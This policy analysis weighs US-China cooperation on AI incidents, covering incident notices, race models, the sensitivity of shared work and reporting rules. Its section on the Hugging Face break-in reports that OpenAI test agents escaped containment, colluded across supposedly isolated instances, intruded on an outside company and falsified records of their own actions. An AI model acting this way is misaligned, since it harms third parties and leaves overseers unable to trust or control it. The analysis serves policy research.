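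Notices help governments suspect the right cases more often, but they do not lower suspicion on average. In 62 of 100 break-ins, suspicion falls to about 10%, and in the other 38 it rises to about 63%, so the average is still 30%. Whether this prevents wrongful retaliation depends on how sure a government wants to be before it acts. The table shows what happens in the same 100 break-ins when a government retaliates above a given level of suspicion.

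| Retaliates if the chance of an attack is above | Notices in use? | Accidents punished as attacks | Attacks left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 70 | 0 |
| 20% | Yes | 14 | 6 |
| 50% | No | 0 | 30 |
| 50% | Yes | 14 | 6 |

Notices greatly help a nervous government, which acts at 20%. Without them it would retaliate every time and be wrong in 70 cases. A cautious government, which acts only above 50%, makes fewer mistakes overall with notices, but it now punishes 14 accidents it would otherwise have ignored, because it finds the lack of a notice suspicious. On these numbers, a notice system is most useful between governments that are quick to assume the worst, though it could cause clashes between patient ones that it is meant to prevent.

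The result is worse if governments often don't know about their own accidents. A laboratory may take days to notice that an agent has escaped, or may not tell its government. Suppose governments learn of only half their accidents in time, and so send notices after 40% of them instead of 80%. The correct probability that an incident was deliberate, given silence, is then 36%. A government that still expects notices after 80% of accidents would put it at 63%, and might retaliate against a rival that did not know about the accident. Before drawing conclusions from silence, a government therefore needs some idea of how quickly the other side hears about accidents at its own companies, and it can also ask the other side directly.

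The example treats all notices alike and assumes that the target knows how often attackers lie. No such figures exist for AI incidents, and attackers would have more reason to lie if notices reliably calmed the other side.

### What makes a notice credible

The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes LaRoche as saying that an AI hotline could be a step in the right direction, but it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking. The calculation suggests that, to give this assurance, the sender should take steps that would sacrifice little after an accident but a lot during an attack.

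A warning is more credible if it comes early. One that arrives before the target has found the intruder lets the target defend itself, which an attacker would normally want to avoid. An attacker loses almost nothing by sending a warning after the damage is done or after a public accusation. But honest senders know least in the first few hours. A short early message, followed by corrections, is probably better than a complete account a week later, provided that both governments have agreed beforehand not to treat corrections as proof of lying.

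Technical detail also helps if the target can check it. The sender could give the time of entry, the network addresses the agent used and the accounts it took over, and the target could compare these with its own records. But an attacker knows these facts too, so accurate detail proves only that the sender knows about the intrusion. The most convincing details are those an attacker would least want to reveal, such as a list of compromised machines that the target hasn't yet found. Even an honest sender can give wrong details, since agents can forge logs, as those in the Hugging Face break-in did. The target might then find the error and trust the sender less.

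The sender can also visibly help to end the incident, for example by shutting down the servers that run the agent and cancelling its passwords. This is persuasive if it happens before an attacker would have got what it wanted. Once the data have been copied or the port has been closed for a week, an attacker would give up nothing by stopping. But stopping an agent quickly may also look like evidence that the government controlled it all along.

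Suppose both governments agree to count only notices that meet these conditions, and that attackers send such a notice 2% of the time. If honest senders can meet the conditions after 80% of accidents, a notice lowers the chance that the incident was an attack from 30% to about 1%. If stricter conditions reduce that share to 40%, a notice still lowers the chance to about 2%, but 42 of the 70 accidents now go without one. Stricter rules make each notice more believable but leave more accidents unexplained. Allowing a quick alert first and a detailed report later would leave fewer accidents unexplained.

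### Why news of an accident is safer to share than news of progress

The information discussed so far is about incidents: what happened, whether anyone ordered it and how to stop it. Information about capabilities, such as how good a laboratory's best model is or how soon the next will be ready, has different effects. Game theorists have found that correcting a rival's mistaken estimate of capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

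Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 1. This investment lowers the team's performance by the same amount, and the team with the highest performance wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

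If two teams know each other's capability and regard losing as no better than a disaster, the team that is behind can drop safety altogether to catch up. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no greater than its lead. With a lead of 0.8 units, it can choose safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 90%. Teams that learn they are nearly level have a strong reason to reduce safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own.

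Their model leaves no room for luck, since the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on its performance k, which is its capability minus its investment in safety:

P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

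The number m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of half a unit, a state wins about 62% of the time if m is 1 and about 99% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and his colleagues described. A state gets 1 if it wins and uses the technology safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and a value in between if its rival succeeds, depending on how hostile the two states are.

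Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close cut safety to win. Public knowledge raises the overall risk only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it lowers the risk, because cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning too little to be worth it.

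The disagreement between the two models therefore comes down to how predictable AI progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when success requires rare expertise or a search through many ideas. AI laboratories build larger versions of known types of model, which looks more like the first case, but they also search for entirely new methods, which looks more like the second.

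Knowing that a rival is far behind doesn't always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. The weaker state holds off deploying until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the wider result, a larger gap between rivals lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

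Some knowledge can be dangerous even when it is about the technology rather than the rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. When both are confident that it can be built and expect a catastrophe to do little enough harm, the trailing state becomes desperate and the leader becomes self-confident. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational for both under a wider range of conditions, because neither is sure that the race can be won.

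These models simplify heavily. In practice companies make most of the choices about safety, and much safety work doesn't slow development by a fixed amount. Still, the models suggest that the United States and China wouldn't necessarily be safer if each knew exactly how good the other's AI was. On one public ranking of chatbots in Stanford University's 2026 AI index, which Huxiu cites, the best American model was only 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one, enough to win about 55% of direct comparisons. Armstrong and his colleagues worry about narrow gaps like this, although public rankings don't cover models that laboratories keep to themselves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. If so, evidence that China was closer than Trump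 thinks could make cooperation harder even though it made his beliefs more accurate.

Any incident report reveals something about capabilities. A government that admits an AI agent from one of its laboratories broke into a well-defended network also reveals that the agent can do so. It can limit the disclosure by reporting when the intrusion happened, which systems it affected, that nobody ordered it, and how to stop the agent, while leaving out how the laboratory trained the model and what else the model can do. The target needs only the first set of facts to protect itself and judge the sender's intent.

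## Judging which issues are low in sensitivity

A government needs less confidence in its rival when it would lose little by cooperating alone, so the choice of issues matters a great deal. Xiao's March essay recommended issues that are "relatively low in political sensitivity yet high in global public relevance", but didn't explain how to identify them. NCAFP (2026), from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a US think tank, offered similar advice about the relationship as a whole, favouring gradual progress in "areas of low sensitivity" over big, flashy deals.

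Political sensitivity is how much a government would risk, in secrets, advantage or domestic standing, by cooperating on an issue. Without a test for it, advice to cooperate on low-sensitivity issues easily becomes circular, because people call an issue low in sensitivity once governments have agreed on it, then use the low sensitivity to explain the agreement. Sensitivity also varies within a subject. On cyberattacks, for example, a public promise not to target hospitals reveals nothing, while a list of unrepaired flaws in hospital software would be useful to an attacker.

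Low sensitivity alone doesn't justify working on an issue. In the September essay, Xiao suggested that AI's effects on children, jobs and education may be the least politically sensitive area and the easiest place to show goodwill. But Xiao thought misuse by non-state actors was perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. Children and jobs were not among the five matters in March, and an agreement about them would do little to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

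### Four questions about what cooperation gives away

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, published an early test of sensitivity. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) asked which subjects experts outside government from the two countries could discuss without leaking anything important. They looked for leaks of know-how for building AI with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities, and of information about how capable a country's current systems are when its government wants to keep that private. For example, a rival that learns that the AI in a country's power grid is fragile knows what to target.

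Bucknall and colleagues proposed a fuller test in April 2025. It amounts to four questions about any proposed cooperation:

1. Would it advance dangerous AI capabilities in general?
2. Would it improve the rival's capabilities in particular?
3. Would it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in national infrastructure?
4. Would it give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a way into software that the two sides build together?

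They applied the questions to four areas of technical work on AI safety and rated the risks as follows.

| Area of work | Advances capabilities generally | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
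| Model evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common format for safety plans. They rank lowest in sensitivity because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. Drafters can leave out any topic that would require secret knowledge.

Verification research develops ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The two sides can limit the checks to properties they have agreed on in advance, so neither has to learn anything new about the other's models. The checks still carry some risk. An inspector counting chips in a data centre may also see how its security works, and a partner that helps design the checking software could hide a flaw in it and use it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest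 publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety research could also be used to train harmful systems, and connecting it to existing national facilities may reveal how those facilities work.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, and a government that shares its best testing methods may help its rival build stronger AI. To find the most dangerous thing a model can do, testers must first get its best performance out of it, and the methods for doing so can also improve the model in ordinary use. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks also draw on specialist knowledge that governments keep secret. Tests for false or biased answers are much less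 risky to share, so the moderate rating for evaluations is an average over very different tests.

These ratings are the researchers' reasoned judgements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. They also apply to research, where people build or study something together, while most of Xiao's agenda consists of governments sending each other messages.

A bigger gap is that none of the four questions covers how cooperation would affect a leader's standing at home. Guest and Williams note that US policymakers sometimes complain about having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. A president could sign a protocol that gives away nothing technical and still face that complaint. Bucknall and colleagues partly recognise this problem when they warn that protocols could become more politicised than the other three areas. They add that states and companies have used international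 standard-setting to favour their own interests.

### Where the two countries' documents agree

Rivals also find a subject easier to discuss if they already see it similarly. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for such subjects in 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line in its original language. They labelled 430 relevant passages, 241 of them from Chinese documents, by the risk or governance method each discussed.

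They called the overlap on a topic strong if most or all of the material showed the two countries understanding it the same way, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
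| Moderate | Systems failing in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing, where testers try to make a model misbehave |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The United States and China agree most on fairly ordinary matters. Both want AI products to work as intended and users to know something about how they work. They agree less on dangerous capabilities than their shared vocabulary suggests. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon beyond what they could already find online. A Chinese government-linked institute that tested models classified hazardous chemicals as illegal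 content, alongside gambling and pornography. American and Chinese officials could therefore both say that they test for chemical risks and mean different things.

Weak overlap on disclosure could be a problem for Xiao's agenda, which begins with exchanging information about failures. The disclosure category covers rules that make AI developers or users tell others about their systems, not exchanges between governments. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and if the two countries require different disclosures from their companies, their reports will be hard to compare.

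An issue can be sensitive even when both countries share a concern about it. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries want to prevent the theft of advanced models' parameters, but this shared concern makes cooperation harder if each government thinks the other is the most likely thief. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommended talking about criminal groups and other non-state actors that both governments fear. They also recommended technical talks on reliability and testing, limited to the safety of commercial products.

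They also recommended that the governments discuss testing models for capabilities that matter to national security, which is close to what Bucknall and colleagues rated as one of the harder areas. Saad Siddiqui helped lead both studies. The results are compatible because two governments may agree that such tests are important and still have good reasons not to show each other how they run them.

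The study has some clear limits. The team didn't formally measure how often coders agreed on labels, though two authors judged each case of overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The samples were also uneven. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies, compared with three of the American ones, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. The team gathered the documents in April 2024 and excluded international declarations because it wanted to know what each country told its own public. That was sensible, but as a result the study provides little evidence of what either government would accept in a negotiation.

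### What has changed since 2024

American policy has changed direction twice. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Julian Gewirtz, who directed China policy at Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that such attitudes had made a dialogue with China impossible because the United States didn't want one. He credited Claude Mythos with changing the administration's mind. In June 2026, according to Xiao, the administration issued an executive order and a memorandum that deal with cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and malicious use, and promote evaluations of frontier models.

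China's public position on AI risk has also shifted. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping made safety one of four main themes and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The conference chair's statement urged cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in 2024, by contrast, China's cybersecurity standards committee mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a draft standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

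A repeat of the study today would probably find more overlap on misuse and cybersecurity, but that wouldn't mean these subjects have become less sensitive. Xiao describes how Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power equipment on security grounds, and how the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in it. Both countries now worry more about cybersecurity, including threats from each other.

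The United States has also widened what it wants to protect. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a declaration on securing AI supply chains that the United States and nine partners signed just before the Shenzhen summit. The signatories promise joint action against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, which they define to include the knowledge used to make it. An official who reads that definition broadly could object to much technical conversation with China.

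### What former negotiators think can work

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked people experienced in talks with China which subjects a government dialogue could handle. The results appeared in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The respondents were seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track 2 talks on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

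Both groups broadly thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful about achieving it. They put only two topics above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software, the publicly available code that companies and governments in both countries run. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered them more urgent.

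This difference could mean that the former officials know better how talks fail, or that they are judging AI by bad experiences with other subjects. Kimmel mentions several such experiences. China suspended a series of dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A 2015 agreement not to steal trade secrets through hacking didn't last, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent. The difference could also arise because Track 2 participants chose to spend their time on this kind of cooperation, so one would expect them to be hopeful about it.

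The groups are so small that the exact ranking deserves little weight, though the broad finding that experienced negotiators expect progress on very few topics is more believable. If one former official changed a rating by two points, the group's average would shift by almost 0.3. That would be enough to move a topic with a close average across the 50% feasibility line, if 50% corresponds to the middle of the scale. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts, and they were all Americans. A poll of former Chinese officials could easily look different, and their answers matter just as much for what is feasible.

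### Why nuclear risk can be easier than it looks

The poll is hard to reconcile with the idea of starting with low-sensitivity issues. The former officials thought nuclear weapons were one of the two most workable topics, even though few subjects are more sensitive.

One reason is precedent, since officials can repeat or extend the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. The form of that agreement probably matters more, because the two leaders stated a principle and neither had to describe a warhead, a command system or an AI model. The answer to each of the four questions is "no" for this statement.

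Two Chinese decisions about nuclear weapons support this reading. China suspended official talks on nuclear arms control, but agreed to the statement only four months later. The statement didn't require openness about forces. Arms control usually requires some, and Kimmel believes that China is unwilling to offer it while trying to catch up with the United States.

The November 2026 understanding on military AI fits the same pattern. Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview, The Straits Times reports, he defended tighter chip limits and called Chinese models dangerous. A more modest example is an unofficial glossary by American and Chinese experts, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, which gives parallel definitions of AI terms used in national security. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for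 U.S.–China Cooperation* says the glossary has survived political disruption because it serves both sides' domestic needs. Although the terms concern military and security matters, defining them reveals very little.

It therefore makes more sense to judge the sensitivity of a particular exchange than that of its subject. This also means the former officials may have been rating only the chance of another statement like the one in 2024, which would do less for safety than the word "feasible" suggests.

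### Why weapons misuse can be harder than it looks

The topics that Kimmel rated highest on feasibility and value combined included AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, model controls to protect against biological dangers, and risks from non-state actors. Kimmel says that experts can discuss these threats in technical terms and that the two governments' interests generally align. Neither government wants a terrorist group to make a pathogen. They also have some practice working together against common threats. In Shenzhen, Xi said that cooperation on drugs, illegal immigration and telecommunications fraud had gone well, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

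But Bucknall and colleagues also worry most about leaks here, because testing a model for such dangers takes specialist knowledge. A good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent includes questions about the hard steps in making one. The answers would help a weapons programme, and a record of which questions each model answered well would show the programme which model to use.

A topic can also get a high combined score because it is important, even if progress on it is unlikely. None of these three topics passed 50% feasibility among the former officials, who thought the subject mattered but doubted that governments could do much about it together.

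The two studies conflict less when the subject is divided into narrower topics. Officials can agree that models should refuse to help with certain weapons, compare which kinds of groups worry them, and say whether their developers test for such help before release. They can do this without exchanging test questions, successful prompts or detailed results. Guest and Williams similarly counted possible paths to catastrophic misuse among the safer topics for outside experts. Kimmel proposes a working group that would begin with easy exchanges of information and become more ambitious later. The early stages look compatible with the four questions, but the later ones may not be.

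The software topic that former officials favoured has the same weakness. The code is public, so discussing it gives away few secrets, and a repair protects everyone who uses it. But whoever hears first about a newly discovered flaw can attack before others have fixed it. Kimmel says a statement of principles might help but that the work requires close cooperation. A government could reduce the danger by reporting the flaw directly to the programmers who maintain the software and telling its rival only when a repair is ready.

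### The five matters compared

The table below applies the four questions to Xiao's five matters. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate these matters, so the ratings extend their reasoning to messages between governments and are open to argument.

| Proposed matter | Advances capabilities generally | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm | Can be shared | Should be held back |
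|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident information | Low | Medium | High if detailed | Medium | What happened, when, and whether it is over | Training methods, defences, unrepaired flaws |
| Baseline principles | Low | Low | Low | Low | The text of the rule | Secret procedures for applying it |
| Misuse | Low to medium | Medium | High if detailed | Medium | Types of threat, what models should refuse | Test questions, successful prompts, intelligence sources |
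| Crisis communication | Low | Low | Low to medium | Medium | Contacts, message formats, urgent facts | How the sender detected the event |
| Notification through international bodies | Low | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | The kind of event, its date, advice on protection | Technical detail until a repair exists |

Baseline principles are the least sensitive issue on the list because they most resemble a protocol. Misuse most resembles evaluations and has the same problems. Incident information falls between the two. Bucknall and colleagues count agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, and on who should be told about one, as protocol work, which is easy by their test. The reports that governments would then send are riskier, since each describes a failure and may show how to cause it again. A crisis line reveals little by itself, but a government could use it to send false reassurance.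 International notification differs mainly in the number of readers, because a detail that Washington would tell Beijing may be unsafe to tell every member of a large organisation.

Several of the higher sensitivity ratings would fall if the governments shared less detail, but a report could then contain too little to be useful. Someone defending a port against an AI agent needs to know how the agent gets in, which is one of the more sensitive facts about it. The two governments would have to settle this trade-off for each type of message.

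Low sensitivity does not guarantee quick results. A communication line does fairly well on all four questions, and the presidents agreed to one in September. But VOA reported in mid-November that it was still not operational and that the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The delay may have little to do with secrecy. Asia Society argues that neither government yet has an institution that combines the technical, security and diplomatic skills such talks need, and that this will limit the dialogue even where both sides are willing.

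### Ratings that go out of date

An issue's sensitivity changes with technology and politics. Bucknall and colleagues point out that precautions which seemed sufficient for AI research in the early 2000s, or for nuclear physics before governments saw it as a security matter, may not be enough once the danger is clearer. A testing method that was safe to share when used on a weak model may need to be kept secret when a stronger one appears. Sensitivity can also fall, as when programmers fix a flaw and everyone installs the fix. This gives governments another reason to send a quick alert first and the details later.

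Political attitudes can change faster than the technology. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing at first responded coolly to Biden's proposal for AI talks, partly out of anger at export controls, but agreed when it saw little downside. Washington's reversal after Mythos took only weeks. Both governments had changed their view of what they stood to lose by talking, though neither had come to trust the other more.

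The exchange on testing that Bessent expects shows why officials would need to keep reassessing how sensitive a topic is. If the two sides compare general practice, such as which risks a developer should check before releasing a model, they are doing low-risk protocol work. If they start comparing ways to get the most dangerous answers out of a particular model, they are sharing evaluation methods, although the agenda item may still be labeled an exchange of best practices.

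## Sharing information about AI incidents and failures

Governments that want to share information about AI incidents first have to agree on what an incident is. The best-known international definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States but not China. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so near misses count as hazards.

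*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps these definitions and uses them as the basis for a reporting form with five grades of severity.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| Incident | Causes harm |
| Serious incident | Causes death, serious harm to health, property or rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
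| Disaster | Disrupts a community or society, perhaps beyond its ability to cope |

Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, so Washington and Beijing could grade the same event differently. A bigger problem is that the grades measure harm, while the risk of miscalculation depends on other factors. If an American AI agent turned off a Chinese port's computers for ten minutes, the harm would be small, and the event would probably be graded an ordinary incident. Beijing could still see it as a rehearsal for a larger attack. In their own reports, the two governments would also need to record whether the AI system acted inside the other country and whether it is still active.

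### Three hard cases

An AI agent might escape from a test, log in to a foreign company's server, read some files and stop. Under the OECD definitions, this is an incident if the company has to pay for an investigation, because financial harm to an organisation counts as harm to property. If the owner never notices, it is probably only a hazard. OpenAI (2026) gave a real example on 28 July, when it reported that its models had entered accounts on several outside services and in two cases had only read what they found. The distinction between incidents and hazards doesn't help the US and Chinese governments much, because the target usually discovers an intruder before it knows how much damage there is. They would do better to report any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a system in the other country, whether or not it did harm.

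Model theft fits the definitions badly. If a spy copies the parameters of an American frontier model, the thief causes the harm, not the model. The theft is at most a hazard, because the thief might later use the model to hurt people. Theft is also awkward to report to a rival. If Washington believes that criminals took the model, Beijing has good reason to want to know, since the criminals could use it against Chinese targets. But if Washington suspects Chinese intelligence, reporting the theft would reveal to the thief that the Americans had noticed. The two governments could agree to report thefts by non-state groups and exclude suspected state thefts.

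The cause of a market crash can be hard to find. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading contributed to the fall, but US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. A similar crash involving AI would be an incident under the OECD definitions because investors would lose money. If the market recovered, the crash might not count as a serious disruption of infrastructure, because the disruption would not be irreversible. The OECD form lets the person reporting call an AI system a "contributing factor" instead of the direct cause, but early on nobody may know whether AI contributed at all. In a useful first report, the government would say that trading systems had behaved abnormally and that it had found no sign of an attack, and would leave the cause open.

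Too low a reporting threshold would also leave governments with a backlog of unread reports. An article in China Daily proposes that the two countries start with shared incident tracking, and gives the example of an AI system producing malicious code. Models do this often enough to create such a backlog quickly. Researchers could collect these cases in a public database instead.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

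In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block this and was running the AI agents in a closed test environment. The agents got out, and over the weekend of 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's passwords and access keys. The company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It had removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

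Two staff members of METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In July OpenAI had thought that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR also found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

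METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts because there were far too many to read themselves. They also did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, well before the period METR studied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

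Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had first tried commercial American models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack material. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines so that no sensitive data left the company. With AI agents reading a log of more than 17,000 events, staff finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

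In the September essay, Xiao wrote that the Chinese model had helped contain the OpenAI agent, and that the case showed the importance of international cooperation. In its own account, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with analysing the log. Hugging Face used a model that Z.ai had already published, so no Chinese official or company had to do anything. The case is good evidence that open-weight models can help defenders, but it provides little evidence about whether the two governments can work together.

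### Who has to report what

In October 2026, Lee and Hedlin argued in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI Safety Channel Should Include") that the most urgent problem for the incident channel is that leading US and Chinese AI companies don't currently provide the information it would need.

In the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies commit to finding and fixing security problems, but Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord doesn't require them to notify a regulator or set a deadline for doing so. A separate government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report hacks and other AI incidents, but it can only recommend them. The government would also struggle to check companies' reports. Its main AI testing agency has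 an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers attempts by a model to escape human control or enter systems without permission, as well as near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its parameters, even if no harm follows.

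Both bills have been in committee since the summer and will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were rewriting it to keep stricter state laws in force and had not released the full new text. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but considers the timing of any law uncertain because a Republican remains in the White House.

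| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill, not passed | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, not passed, under revision | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers | 15 days |
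| China's cybersecurity incident rules | In force | Network operators | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

Some states have gone further than Congress, but their laws are narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and that New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of the four require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face break-in met all of these conditions. An official from California's emergency office, which receives the reports, told state legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold",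 according to Mission Local.

California's law, the country's main state AI law, did not require OpenAI to report the year's best-known AI incident. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York's bill once looked stricter. Alexandra Tsalidis, an AI policy researcher, praised it in San Francisco Public Press for covering stolen models where California's fell short. If Arnold and Llerena are right about the definition New York now uses, the state no longer has that advantage. In Utah, a bill that would have required reports within 15 days failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

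The California statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, allows state officials to send developers' reports to the federal government, but they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. The statute keeps the reports out of public records, and its list of recipients includes no foreign governments.

China has more binding rules, but they leave a similar gap. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that most of them apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China. They may not cover a laboratory accident before release or the release of an open-weight model. A recent Chinese safety framework mentions models that deceive their testers or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance.

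China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report all but minor incidents within hours, much sooner than any American rule on AI requires. A company that suffered a break-in would usually report it under these rules, but it is less clear that a Chinese laboratory would have to report that its AI agents had broken into somebody else's network.

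Lee and Hedlin add that several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, and that many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that have no power to inspect company records. Xiao sees the same "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Officials who receive a report may not understand it well enough to judge what is safe to send abroad.

### What a report would contain

The OECD form has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, country, developer, and measures taken are optional. This suits a public database that people fill in after the event. But a government that may be under attack first needs to know when and where the event happened and whether it has stopped, and can wait for the severity grade.

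The table below shows a shorter report for the two governments, using the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The ratings are rough judgements.

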